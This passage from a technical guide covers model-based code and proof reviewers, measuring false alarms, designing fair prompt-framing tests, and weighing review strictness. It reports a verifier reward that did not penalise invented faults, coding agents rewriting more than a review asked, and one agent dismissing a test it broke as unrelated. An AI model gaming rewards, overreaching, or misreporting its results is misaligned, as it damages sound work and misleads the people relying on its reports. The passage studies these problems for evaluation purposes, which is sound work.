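The demand for cited code may not fully explain the higher score. The revised prompts also tell the reviewer to include any bug the critic adds, whatever the critic's verdict. That rule alone would have kept the bug in the second case. Because the prompts tell the reviewer to keep every finding when the critic agrees, they would not have helped in the first case unless the critic had become more skeptical. Separate figures for precision and recall would help show which change mattered, but the published comparison gives only F1.

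The gaps may also be partly noise, and the scores have no error bars. If the difference between two methods on a single pull request has a standard deviation of about 0.25, the average difference over 100 pull requests has a standard error of 0.025. A gap would then need to reach about 0.05 to be clearly more than chance. That standard deviation is plausible, given that the second case alone shows a difference of 0.38. The original critic scored 0.038 below the single reviewer and the revised critic scored 0.038 above it, so neither gap is large enough. The gap of 0.076 between the two sets of prompts is large enough, but Qiu and Gill revised the prompts after studying failures on the same benchmark, which favours the revised version.

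The answer key is another source of uncertainty. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, Kumar reports 0.75 for the benchmark's judging procedure and 0.616 when a second model did the judging. The eight models in that study found only 15–31% of the issues that people had raised. An F1 of 0.495 requires a recall of at least 33% even with perfect precision, so the two studies probably differ in which pull requests they use or what they count as a match.

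*OpenCodeReview* uses a second stage that can only delete the reviewer's comments. This stage sees the comments and the code change, but not the other files that the reviewer consulted, and it deletes a comment only if the change itself contradicts it. This protects real findings that depend on code outside the change, but it also lets through false findings about that code.

Errors at this stage do more harm when a coding agent acts on the objections. In one repair task that Qiu and Gill describe, the review included a question about what would happen if a user called a certain method separately, and the critic did not remove it. The agent then rewrote more code than the task required, and its 32-line patch failed the hidden tests, which a 24-line patch written without review passed. Across 500 such tasks, adding the reviewer and critic still raised the success rate from 71.6% to 75.2%,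 but used about 4.5 times as many tokens.

### Training a verifier not to invent faults

Prompts are not the only source of spurious findings, because training can reward them too. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to check proofs by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The verifier lists the issues it finds in a proof and gives a score *s*′ of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. If *s* is the score that experts gave the same proof, a correctly formatted answer earned

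*R*(score) = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

The list of issues has no effect on this reward. A verifier that scores a fatally flawed proof 0 gets the same reward whether it found the actual flaw or made one up. The training therefore doesn't discourage inventing errors, as long as the scores are right.

The remedy was a second model, the meta-verifier, which rates the verifier's analysis. Experts rated a set of analyses, giving 0 if none of the reported defects was real, 0.5 if only some were, and 1 if all were real and the analysis's wording and score were also sound. The meta-verifier learned to reproduce these ratings. Shao and colleagues then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The table shows the effect for a proof with a fatal flaw, assuming the meta-verifier is right.

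| Verifier's answer | Reward for the score alone | Reward with meta-verification |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0, real issues only | 1 | 1 |
| Score 0, real and invented issues | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score 0, invented issues only | 1 | 0 |
| Score 1, no issues | 0 | 0 |

The meta-verifier is instructed not to penalise an analysis for missing errors, so only the score penalises a missed error. For a proof with a minor error, where *s* is 0.5, a verifier that reports nothing and gives a 1 receives a reward of 0.5, while one that gives the correct score for an invented reason receives 0. The combined reward is therefore higher for overlooking a minor error than for inventing one.

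Meta-verification raised the average rating of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores remained equally accurate. The verifier apparently gave better reasons for its verdicts, but the verdicts were not right more often, which means more right-reason hits and no gain in recall. The evidence is somewhat circular because the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the measurement, so the verifier may partly have learned to write analyses that this particular model rates highly.

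Shao and colleagues also used the two models together to label new proofs. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and an analysis that reported problems counted only if a majority of meta-checks confirmed them. If enough confirmed analyses agreed on the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a legitimate problem, the proof received a 1. The remaining proofs went to human experts or were discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. It depends on the assumption that checking a stated objection is easier than finding an error. The next study tested that assumption.

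### Setting a limit on false alarms

In October 2026, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, built a two-stage reviewer around a fixed limit on false alarms. They had in mind researchers who use models to attack hard problems. Sound solutions are rare there, and losing one is costly, but experts don't have time to read every flawed attempt. The aim is therefore to reject as many flawed proofs as possible while rejecting no more than a share τ of the sound ones:

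maximise recall, subject to false-alarm rate ≤ τ

The first stage, the proposer, examines the whole proof, then its parts, then parts of those parts. For each suspected error, it must state the location, the faulty claim, what is wrong with it and how the error affects the result. The validator receives the problem, the full proof and one suspected error. It decides whether the error is not real, minor or substantial, and repeats the decision 16 times. A proof's score is the highest number of "substantial" votes for any one error, and the system rejects the proof if the score reaches a threshold.

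The two prompts are deliberately biased in opposite directions. The proposer is told to err towards flagging when an essential step clearly lacks a justification. The validator is told that "False FAIL is worse than missed FAIL." Its prompt also includes a standard for the kind of work under review. For research-level proofs, for example, the validator should accept a coherent sketch and treat a missing derivation as minor unless there is a specific reason to think the argument fails.

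The table gives recall when at most 5% of sound proofs are rejected. In voting, the same model judges the whole proof 16 times and rejects it if enough verdicts are negative.

| Model and set of proofs | Voting | Proposer and validator | With a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Putnam competition | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, olympiad level | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
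| gpt-oss-120b, research level | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |
| gpt-5-mini, Putnam competition | 58.1% | 82.9% | – |
| gpt-5-mini, olympiad level | 82.9% | 85.7% | – |
| gpt-5-mini, research level | 42.6% | 60.0% | – |

On the Putnam proofs, gpt-oss-120b with voting let through 61.6% of the flawed proofs. With the proposer and validator, it let through 29.6%, so experts would have 52% fewer flawed proofs to read. Adding more votes did not have this effect. In one test, going from 16 to 64 votes changed recall from 41.4% to 39.7%, while the proposer and validator reached 86.2% with the same number of tokens, about 128,000 per proof.

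The validator can confirm only errors the proposer has raised. On the olympiad-level proofs, it already confirmed an error in nearly every flawed proof for which the proposer had suggested a substantial one. Training the validator could therefore add almost nothing to recall, which stayed just below 85% on these proofs.

These figures overstate what a team could expect, because Nie and colleagues chose each threshold using the same proofs they report results on. The false-alarm limits also depend on very few proofs. The research-level set has 35 sound proofs, so a 5% limit permits one false alarm. When no false alarms were allowed, gpt-oss-120b's recall on the Putnam proofs fell from 70.4% to 0%, because at least one sound proof drew a spurious objection that all 16 validator votes confirmed.

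In a separate test, they chose the threshold as a team would have to, before seeing the test proofs. They scored 100 other sound Putnam proofs, ranked the scores, and set the threshold at the *k*th smallest. The system rejects only proofs that score above it. Here *k* is the smallest number for which

Σ C(100, *j*) (1 − τ)^*j* τ^(100 − *j*) ≤ 0.10, summed from *j* = *k* to 100

For a limit of 5%, *k* is 99, so at most one of the 100 sound proofs may score above the threshold. If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, a result that good would occur only 3.7% of the time. The procedure therefore guarantees, with at least 90% confidence, that the false-alarm rate on similar sound proofs is within the limit.

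| Limit on false alarms | Method | Sound proofs rejected, of 50 | Flawed proofs rejected, of 58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Voting | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | Proposer and validator | 2 | 45 |
| 10% | Voting | 1 | 17 |
| 10% | Proposer and validator | 3 | 47 |

Voting could not reject any proofs under the stricter limit, because all 16 verdicts were negative for at least two of the 100 sound proofs. Under the 10% limit, the rates imply a d' of about 1.5 for voting and 2.4 for the two-stage method. These values are imprecise because there were so few false alarms, but the improvement is much too large to be only a change of criterion.

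The guarantee covers only new work that resembles the 100 proofs. In the Putnam test, the sound proofs are official solutions and the flawed ones were written by models, so the system may partly have been distinguishing polished solutions from model output. A sound proof by a model might draw more objections than an official solution would. On the olympiad-level proofs, which were all written by models, the two stages still beat voting, though by only 2.8 points with gpt-5-mini.

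Nie and colleagues also ran the system with stronger models on 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI. It found nontrivial mistakes in all 11, which experts confirmed, although the main results held after revision. The account of this test does not give the number of spurious objections, so the test shows that the system can find errors in difficult work but not how much expert time it wastes.

### Refuting by argument and by execution

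A validator can refute a finding by reasoning about it or by running code. Running the code quickly settles part of the dispute over `last_entries`. It confirms the finding about n = 0 and refutes the one about an index error. It also confirms that the function crashes on None, but that finding is spurious because the requirement rules out None. Running the code shows what it does, but someone must still read the requirement to decide whether that behavior is a defect.

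Most kinds of work allow some of each.

| Work | What a test can settle | What still needs an argument |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Whether an input produces the alleged output, or an exploit succeeds | Whether the requirement forbids it |
| Proof in ordinary language | Whether a counterexample breaks a claim, or a formula gives the right numbers | Whether a gap needs filling |
| Plan with fixed rules | Whether each step is possible when its turn comes | Whether the plan serves its purpose |
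| Plan that depends on judgement | Little, apart from what a rehearsal reveals | Whether a risk is likely and serious enough to matter |
| Research manuscript | Whether the numbers agree and the analysis can be repeated | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion |

Where an objection can be tested, a test has an advantage over any number of further opinions because its result does not depend on what the models believe. The OpenSSL case shows this most clearly. Jin and Chen's filter had the same advantage because it ran each proposed fix, though it also had unusually good tests.

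Tests can mislead too. In one of Agarwal's campaigns, a test meant to expose a leak in the wolfSSL encryption library detected a value that the test itself had computed, so its confirmation of the flaw was invalid. A test that fails to reproduce a defect is weaker evidence than one that succeeds, since the defect may need different timing or, as with lcms2, a different input. A validator should therefore refute a finding only if the test checks the specific claim in that finding.

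Validators sometimes have little besides argument to rely on. No program can run the C++ standard to show which wording is wrong, though compilers can disagree about it. Agarwal's agents still caught all four false reports of substantive defects in the standard. Several agents from one model family had confirmed one of these, although the wording was a deliberate choice that the committee had recorded only in a paper's revision history. That missing paper settled the matter, as a list of conventions can settle a dispute over a proof.

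*Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026) suggests how to sort valid objections from false ones when they must be judged mainly by argument. Koren had Claude Opus 4.8 propose results in economic theory and told OpenAI's Codex to break them. Codex overturned three claims, one with a small counterexample showing that an incentive property held only on average. It also produced many false objections, which typically treated a standard convention as an error or demanded needless generality. The valid objections gave a concrete counterexample or identified a specific step that did not follow. Koren advises checking the algebra by hand before accepting or rejecting any objection. This is one researcher's experience with a single problem, but it agrees with what other reviewers of proofs have found.

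Some findings can be neither confirmed nor refuted, and the validator's instructions must specify how to handle them. *OpenCodeReview* keeps such findings, while Nie and colleagues' validator treats an unverified error as not real. If no one manages to reproduce a race condition, the first system could still report it, but the second would probably discard it.

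## Running a fair comparison of framings

Few published studies change only the framing, so a team that wants to know whether a hostile instruction helps its own reviewer will usually have to run its own test. A fair test has seven steps.

1. Collect real pieces of work in matched versions, one with a known defect and one without it.
2. Fix the model, its settings, the context it sees, the output format and the token limit.
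3. Change one of the five components of the instruction, such as the role, and write several paraphrases of each version.
4. Run every item several times under every prompt, mixing the order so that an update to the model affects all prompts alike.
5. Count hits, right-reason hits and false alarms.
6. Read a sample of the apparent false alarms by hand, without knowing which prompt produced them.
7. Calculate the difference between the framings, with an interval.

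### Choosing the items

A team's own bug fixes are a good source of pairs, because the code before a fix has a defect that the code after it no longer has. The reviewer should see one version at a time, without the commit message. For the hardware benchmark, Mahmud also removed comments that gave away the answer, dropped tasks whose specification contradicted the reference design, and kept only one pair per design. 114 of the 363 candidate pairs remained.

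If the test set has no items without defects, any prompt that makes the reviewer object more will seem better. A simple check is to score an imaginary reviewer that rejects everything. If it would rank first, the test can't compare framings.

Planting defects is easier than collecting real ones, but reviewers also find planted defects more easily, as they did in the hardware benchmark. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) had models audit the documentation in a personal repository for statements that were no longer true. The repository held notes and small scripts for the owner's job search, language study and paperwork. It contained 47 real stale statements and 20 planted ones. The table gives the average share found over three runs.

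| Model | Real | Planted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 26% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41% | 83% |

The type of planted error mattered too. The models found wrong schedule times in all 27 attempts, but wrong descriptions of what a script does in only 6 of 18. A test made up of errors like the schedule times would show no difference between framings, because every framing would have a recall of 100%. The same problem arises with research manuscripts, where all the review systems tested in *Beyond Imitation* (2026) did worse on real mistakes than on planted contradictions.

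Near-perfect recall under every prompt therefore suggests that the defects are too crude. Planting defects can also leave traces outside the text. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had to configure Git, the version-control system, to hide which files had changed, because the models could otherwise have checked.

Testing the hostile prompt only on defects that the neutral reviewer missed also biases the comparison. Suppose a neutral reviewer has a 60% chance of catching each of 100 defects on any run. One run misses about 40 of them, and a second run with the same prompt would catch about 24 of those 40. A hostile prompt that worked no better than the neutral one would also catch about 24, and the team would wrongly credit the hostile framing for finding them.

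Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, found this effect in a benchmark of "skills", packages of instructions for coding agents. In 823 of 1,421 comparisons, the agent had failed every run without the skill, so adding the skill could not make the result worse. A rule that decided whether to load a skill based on the agent's score without it seemed to improve results by 2–3 points. When they shuffled the "with skill" and "without skill" labels, which removed any real effect, the rule still seemed to gain 4–7 points. On fresh runs, it gave no significant improvement.

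One remedy for this kind of noise is to select items using one set of runs and measure the baseline again on another. *Phantom Gains* (2026) chose mathematics problems that a model solved about half the time in eight attempts, then measured each problem again with 128 new attempts.

But fresh runs are not enough to compare framings. Suppose two prompts each reliably catch 60 of the 100 defects, but not the same 60. If the team tests only the 40 that the neutral prompt misses, that prompt will score zero however often the team repeats it, while the hostile prompt might catch 24. The two prompts are equally good, but the selection leaves out every defect that only the neutral one catches. The team should choose items without looking at the results of either framing. If it wants hard items, it can use a different model to pick them.

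### Keeping everything else the same

Small differences in what the reviewer sees can affect the results more than the framing does. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested a model auditor on programs that each carried out one step of a scientific calculation. At first, the task text opened with the whole research problem, and the auditor flagged 68.7% of the correct programs in at least one of eight readings, sometimes objecting that a single step did not solve the whole problem. When Dong rewrote the text to name the step as the deliverable, keeping the programs the same, that rate fell to 36.0% and recall fell from 87.7% to 72.8%. A team that improved its task description while adding a hostile role could not tell which change had affected the results.

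A hostile prompt can also make a reviewer reason more. A reviewer told to attack every line may write far more than one asked a plain question, and it may find more defects because of the extra reasoning. A difference in tokens used per review is a sign of this. Setting the same token limit for both prompts doesn't rule it out, because a limit restricts only the longest answers.

More tokens don't always help. In Mahmud's experiment, asking for a step-by-step trace after the verdict tripled the length of the output without improving accuracy. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* found that switching ten models between low and medium reasoning effort changed neither their accuracy nor the balance of their errors. But those judges were given the verified answer, so their task required less reasoning than looking for an unknown bug.

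More readings do raise the rates. In another of Dong's tests, on general-purpose code, the auditor caught 10.7% of the defective programs in one reading. Counting a program as flagged if the auditor objected in any of eight readings raised recall to 30.0%, with false alarms on 16.0% of the correct programs. Both framings therefore need the same number of readings and the same rule for combining the results.

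If the hostile prompt uses more tokens, the team can add a third prompt that specifies the same procedure in neutral words. Comparing results from the hostile prompt and this control gives a better estimate of the hostility's effect.

### How far rewording alone moves verdicts

Two neutral wordings of the same question will still produce some different verdicts. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured this with 25 models and 880 items. One pair of wordings was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", both requiring a yes or no. Each model answered each prompt twice, so the researchers could subtract how often it disagreed with itself on the same wording from how often it disagreed across wordings.

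| Task | Average loss of agreement from rewording |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Is a statement correct? | 5.7 points |
| Which of two answers is better? | 4.5 points |
| Which of two passages is more relevant? | 3.4 points |

These averages leave out models with less than 90% self-agreement on a task. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the coherence scale to high or low, the loss fell to 7.4 points. An accept-or-reject review is most like the question about correct statements, where the loss ranged from 1.2 to 14.0 points depending on the model. These figures count changed verdicts in both directions, and opposite changes cancel out in an error rate. But if most changes go the same way, rewording alone could move a false-alarm rate by several points, as much as many claimed effects of framing.

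The October 2026 comparison of judge designs changed more than the wording, since its longer prompts added instructions and examples. Changing the level of detail altered 2.5% of verdicts overall, but 17.5% of those on ambiguous items. A few verdicts can also change the study's leniency score substantially. Leniency is the share of a judge's errors that consist of accepting a wrong answer, and at an average accuracy of 96.5%, a judge makes only about 21 errors on the 600 items. The reported 29-point fall in leniency, from 81.3% to 52.4%, therefore reflects a difference of about six verdicts, with about 11 wrong acceptances instead of 17.

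Comparing one neutral prompt with one hostile prompt cannot separate the effect of the framing from the effect of the particular wording. Testing several paraphrases of each helps control for this. For example, a team could test four neutral and four hostile wordings on the same 100 clean items.

| | False-alarm rate of each wording | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10%, 12%, 13%, 17% | 13% |
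| Hostile | 15%, 19%, 22%, 24% | 20% |

With only one wording of each framing, the team might have found anything from a 2-point fall in false alarms to a 14-point rise. With all eight wordings, the difference is a 7-point rise. The spread within each row gives a standard error of about 2.4 points, and a *t* interval with six degrees of freedom runs from 1 to 13 points. Hostile framing probably raises false alarms here, but four wordings per framing are too few to estimate the increase precisely.

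The paraphrases must all ask for the same decision, and each answer word must mean the same thing in every paraphrase. An earlier version of JudgeSense included a prompt that reversed the meaning of the answers, which inflated every model's disagreement. For a framing test, the hostile paraphrases should also be about equally harsh. Someone who hasn't seen the results should check this.

The team should also repeat one prompt unchanged and analyse the two sets of results as if they came from different framings. If the analysis finds a clear difference, something other than the prompt is changing. Noise can also depend on the software around the model. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent program that sent items in batches of fifty, its agreement with itself on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. The team should therefore run the test in the system that will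 run the reviews.

### Scoring the findings and checking the labels

To count right-reason hits, someone has to compare each objection with the known defect. A model can do most of this, but it should not be told which framing produced the objection, and it may favour objections from related models. In Mahmud's study, the two models that judged explanations agreed on 93% of them, but each rated explanations from its own developer's models more favourably, by up to 9 points. A person checked the 50 explanations labelled false and confirmed 48 of the labels.

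When defective items are wrongly labeled clean, a stricter reviewer looks worse than it is, as with the flawed proofs that graders had marked correct. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's audits, the models raised eight false alarms in nine runs, but they also found nine stale statements that the answer key had missed. An automatic comparison with the key would have counted those nine as false alarms too. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) scored reviews against planted errors, so a correct finding about an older defect counted as a false positive. Dong also found real defects in supposedly clean reports and datasets by reading every flag the auditor had raised on them.

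A "defective" label can also be wrong, and then a correct approval counts as a miss. Three of the mislabelled modules that Mahmud removed had made most of the models seem to miss 30–50% of the bugs written by one code generator. Without those modules, nine of the twelve models missed none of that generator's bugs. In Dong's tests of general-purpose code, auditors from three model families all passed the same 57 of the 110 defective programs. Two model raters judged that for 44 of these, the written specification didn't determine what the hidden tests required.

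A "defective" item that every model approves, or a "clean" item that several models reject for the same reason, may be mislabelled and is worth reading first. The team should then read a random sample of the other errors under both framings, including misses. If a label is wrong, the team should correct it for every prompt and recalculate all the rates. Removing wrongly counted false alarms from only the hostile reviewer's total would favour that reviewer.

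### How many clean items are enough?

A reviewer that raises no false alarms on 50 clean items may still have a false-alarm rate of about 6%. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* independent items is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The highest rate that still gives this result at least 5% of the time is

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

| Clean items, none flagged | Highest plausible false-alarm rate |
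|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The "auditor" in the backtest experiment flagged none of its 48 clean items, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 6%. At that rate, it would raise 57 false alarms in a batch of 1,000 backtests with 50 defective ones. Even if it caught every defect, fewer than half of its flags would be correct.

When a reviewer raises no false alarms in a test, the usual formula for the standard error of a rate *p*, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives zero, which wrongly implies that the reviewer could never raise one. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows by simulation that the formula also gives intervals that are too narrow at other rates when the test is small. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, either of which takes only a few lines of code. For 0 flags out of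 50, the two-sided 95% Wilson interval runs from 0 to 7.1%.

A test with too few clean items can also fail to detect the false alarms a prompt adds. Dong added one sentence to the auditor's rules, telling it to look for what the visible tests did not cover. The auditor then flagged 25 of 56 defective programs, up from 10. On 56 correct programs, its false-alarm rate rose by 12.5 points, but the interval ran from −3.6 to 26.8, so the true effect could have been anywhere from no increase to a very large one. In a larger test with 150 correct programs, the rule raised the false-alarm rate by 20.7 points, with an interval from 12.8 to 28.8. A team that stopped after the smaller test might have reported more defects found and "no significant increase" in false alarms.

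### Comparing two framings on the same items

Both framings review the same items, so the team can compare them item by item. In the example above, the neutral wording flagged 12 of the 100 clean items and the hostile wording flagged 22.

| | Hostile flags | Hostile passes |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral flags | 9 | 3 |
| Neutral passes | 13 | 75 |

Only the 16 items on which they disagree tell the framings apart. If *b* items are flagged only by the hostile prompt and *c* only by the neutral one, the difference is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

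√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

With *b* = 13, *c* = 3 and *n* = 100, the difference is 10 points and the standard error is 3.9, so the 95% interval runs from 2.4 to 17.6 points. If the team ignored the pairing and treated the rates as coming from separate sets of items, the interval would run from −0.3 to 20.3 points, and the team could not rule out that the framing made no difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the gain from pairing a "free" reduction in variance. Pairing reduces the variance because some items are harder than others for both prompts.

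Five runs of 100 items produce 500 verdicts per framing, but not 500 independent ones. When Mahmud ran three models five times on each module, 93–94% of the modules got the same verdict every time. If every rerun in the example gave the same verdicts as the first, treating them as independent would produce a narrower interval of 6.6 to 13.4 points, even though the reruns added no information. Averaging the runs for each item first, then calculating the error from the differences between items, avoids this problem.

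```python
import numpy as np

# neutral and hostile hold 1 for a flag and 0 for a pass:
# one row per clean item, one column per run
d = hostile.mean(axis=1) - neutral.mean(axis=1)
se = d.std(ddof=1) / np.sqrt(len(d))
print(d.mean(), d.mean() - 1.96 * se, d.mean() + 1.96 * se)
```

The same code works for recall if the rows are defective items. With both differences, the team can tell whether the framing improved detection (d') or only lowered the criterion (c). Items from the same source file or project are not independent either, so the team should resample or average whole projects. On one reading test where many questions shared a passage, Miller found that allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error. The Python library *evalci* (2026) handles paired and repeated data. For small sets, the interval above becomes too narrow, and the team can instead use the Bayesian version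 of the paired comparison from Bowyer and colleagues.

This interval reflects the choice of items, while the earlier one, from 1 to 13 points, reflects the choice of wordings. Resampling items and wordings together gives one interval that reflects both.

Extra runs reduce only the randomness in a model's answers, so their benefit soon levels off. In an example by Miller in which the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, two runs per question cut the variance of the average score by a third and four runs cut it by half, but extra runs can never cut it by more than two thirds. After a few runs per item, the budget is better spent on more items. A single run can still mislead badly. In three runs of the same audit, Claude Haiku 5.5 found from 7 to 18 of the 47 real stale statements. Miller advises against reducing this noise by lowering the model's temperature (the setting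 for how random its answers are), because that changes the behaviour under test.

Before starting, the team can estimate the smallest difference that the test will detect four times out of five. This is about 2.8 standard errors, or 11 points in the example. To detect a 5-point difference with the same rate of disagreement, the team would need about 500 clean items. A small difference in a smaller test is uninformative and doesn't show that two framings are equally good.

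Picking the best-scoring prompt from many biases its score upward. If ten hostile wordings are equally good and each measured rate has an independent error of 3 points, the best-scoring one will appear about 4.6 points better than it is. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls this the winner's curse and finds that standard intervals can be too narrow when the leading options are nearly tied. The team should choose the wording on one set of items and report its results on another.

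### What a report on a framing should state

| Information | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The full text of every prompt | To see whether anything besides the framing changed |
| The model version, settings, context and dates | To repeat the test |
| The source of the items and how the team chose them | To rule out crude defects and selection on a framing's results |
| The number of defective items, clean items and runs | To judge how precise the rates can be |
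| Hits, right-reason hits and false alarms for each framing, as counts | To separate better detection from more objections |
| The results of the hand check, for each framing | To see how far wrong labels affect the rates |
| The paired difference in each rate, with an interval clustered by item | To judge whether chance could explain it |
| The range across paraphrases and across repeats of one prompt | To compare the effect of framing with that of wording and noise |
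| The average number of tokens per review | To see whether one prompt bought more reasoning |
| The number of prompts tried, and whether the final test used new items | To allow for the winner's curse |

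## Choosing how strict the reviewer should be

A harsher framing usually raises both recall and the false-alarm rate. Once a team has measured both changes, its decision whether to use the framing depends on how common defects are and how much harm a missed defect or a false alarm does.

### When a stricter framing pays

Suppose a share *b* of items is defective, a miss costs *M* and a false alarm costs *A*. Here *M* is the extra cost of discovering a defect later instead of during review. If a stricter framing raises recall by ΔH, it saves ΔH × *b* × *M* per item reviewed. If it raises the false-alarm rate by ΔFA, it adds a cost of ΔFA × (1 − *b*) × *A*. The stricter framing pays when the saving exceeds the cost:

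ΔH × *b* × *M* > ΔFA × (1 − *b*) × *A*

Rearranging gives the lowest ratio of costs at which it pays:

*M*/*A* > (ΔFA/ΔH) × (1 − *b*)/*b*

In the example of 200 items, 20% of which were defective, the harsher reviewer caught ten more defects and raised about 33 more false alarms. Using it is worthwhile only if a miss does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. If 5% of the items were defective, with the same recall and false-alarm rates, a miss would have to do more than about 16 times as much harm.

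The table applies the rule to this example and to two experiments from earlier sections. If a cell contains the number N, a miss must be more than N times as harmful as a false alarm.

| Change | 50% defective | 20% defective | 5% defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsher reviewer in the 200-item example | 0.8 | 3.3 | 16 |
| "Aggressive" prompt for research proposals, average of 12 models | 1.0 | 4.1 | 20 |
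| Asking GPT-4o to explain its verdicts on MBPP programs | 10 | 41 | about 200 |

GPT-4o already caught almost all the bugs, so each additional catch came with many false alarms. Signal tracing cut Gemma's false alarms without lowering recall, so apart from the extra tokens it uses, it is an improvement however missed bugs are weighed against false alarms.

When a reviewer produces a list of findings, a team can skip the base rate and count the extra false positives for each extra real error found. A second round of review that adds eight false positives per real error is worthwhile only if missing an error is more than eight times as bad as handling a false positive.

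The rule compares two framings, but a third may be better than both. Lowering the threshold slightly adds hits in proportion to the height of the defective curve at that point, and false alarms in proportion to the height of the clean curve. For normal curves of equal width, the ratio of those heights is e^(d'*c*). The total cost is lowest where the saving from a slight change equals its cost:

*c* = ln[(1 − *b*)*A* / (*b**M*)] / d'

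With a d' of 1.53 and 20% of items defective, the neutral reviewer's criterion of 0.51 is best if a miss does about 1.8 times as much harm as a false alarm, and the harsher reviewer's criterion of −0.27 is best if it does about six times as much. If a miss does 3.3 times as much harm, the two reviewers' errors do equal harm overall, and a criterion of 0.12 would reduce that total by about 7%.

The base rate of defects can change whether a reviewer should be biased toward or against objecting. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion is −0.60 when 20% of items are defective, which favors objecting, and 0.42 when 5% are, which favors not objecting.

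### Blocking, advising and feeding a validator

The same false alarm does more harm if it can stop a merge than if it is only a comment. Suppose a missed defect causes ten hours of work (an invented figure) and 5% of changes are defective. The harsher reviewer then needs a ratio of about 16.

| Use of the reviewer | Cost of a false alarm | Value of an extra hit | Ratio | Ratio needed | Does it pay? |
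|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the merge | 2 hours | 10 hours | 5 | 16 | No |
| Only advises | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 | 16 | Yes |
| Feeds a validator, which can block the merge | 2 hours | 10 hours | 5 | 2.6 | Yes |

An extra hit from the advisory reviewer is worth only five hours because, in this example, authors act on half of the correct warnings. On the earlier batch of pull requests, the validator kept 90% of real findings and 15% of spurious ones, so it divides the ratio needed by six. This doesn't include the cost of running the validator, which may also do worse on the findings that a harsher prompt adds.

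Authors may also act on a smaller share of warnings as false alarms rise. In the 200-item example, suppose they act on 60% of the neutral reviewer's 24 correct flags, which fixes about 14 defects. If the harsher reviewer's extra false alarms lead them to act on only 40% of its 34 correct flags, they still fix about 14, even though that reviewer found ten more defects.

### When the author acts on a bad objection

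A spurious finding wastes the time of a developer who rejects it, and one who believes it may change sound work and introduce a defect. In *False positive identification rate* (Paf, 2026), an exchange between readers of the Linux news site LWN, iabervon warned that a reviewer could catch half of all bugs and still make code worse if its other comments led developers to add more bugs. Paf thought the worry was overblown, having not yet seen the tool in question firmly report a bug and be wrong.

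Coding agents may be more likely than people to act on everything they read. In Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), one agent wrote a fix for a software task, a second reviewed it and a third addressed the comments. To isolate the damage that review can do, Imbue took 15 solutions that already passed every test. The reviewer raised issues in eight of them. It asked for more tests in six, and in the other two it reported a logic error or a risk of failure at runtime, which Imbue describes as real issues or potential edge cases.

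After the third agent had addressed the comments, one of the 15 solutions no longer passed its tests. The agent had changed more than the reviewer requested, which Imbue calls overreach. In another of Imbue's examples, Claude Opus had correctly fixed how the web browser qutebrowser reads colours. The reviewer requested regression tests. Claude Sonnet added them but also rewrote the rounding, which broke an existing test. It then dismissed the failure as unrelated to its changes.

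Most of these comments were fair, so the experiment measures the risk of acting on a review of working code, not just the harm from spurious findings. One regression among eight reviewed solutions is also very little evidence, since the 95% Wilson interval for the rate runs from 2% to 47%.

Still, even a low rate of such damage limits how strict a reviewer should be. If a share *k* of false alarms causes a new defect as harmful as a missed one, the harm from each false alarm, *A*, is at least *kM*, even if reading it takes no time, so *M*/*A* cannot exceed 1/*k*. At a base rate of 5%, the harsher reviewer in the example is worth using only if *M*/*A* is at least about 16, which is impossible if more than about 6% of its false alarms lead to new defects.

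Longer reviews made the overreach worse. On one task, a reviewer raised three quality issues in a solution that passed 16 of 17 tests. Sonnet changed four lines when given a short summary of the issues, and the score stayed the same. When given the full explanation, it changed 113 lines across eight files, and the solution passed only eight tests. Over 64 trials on 16 tasks, Sonnet changed an average of 46 lines after full reviews and 19 after summaries. Opus, a stronger model, changed an average of 11 lines after full reviews and 9 after summaries.

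Imbue reduced the damage by changing the instruction to the agent that acts on the review. The agent was originally instructed to fix the issues identified. Softer versions let it skip any issue it was not confident of fixing, and they eliminated Sonnet's worst regressions. A team that keeps a strict reviewer can therefore limit the harm by softening this instruction, although a person then needs to look at the skipped issues.

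The pipeline also had benefits. In one case, the review led all four versions of the fixing agent to repair a solution that had failed one of 23 tests. But the average score across tasks did not change significantly.

### Vulnerability reports at curl

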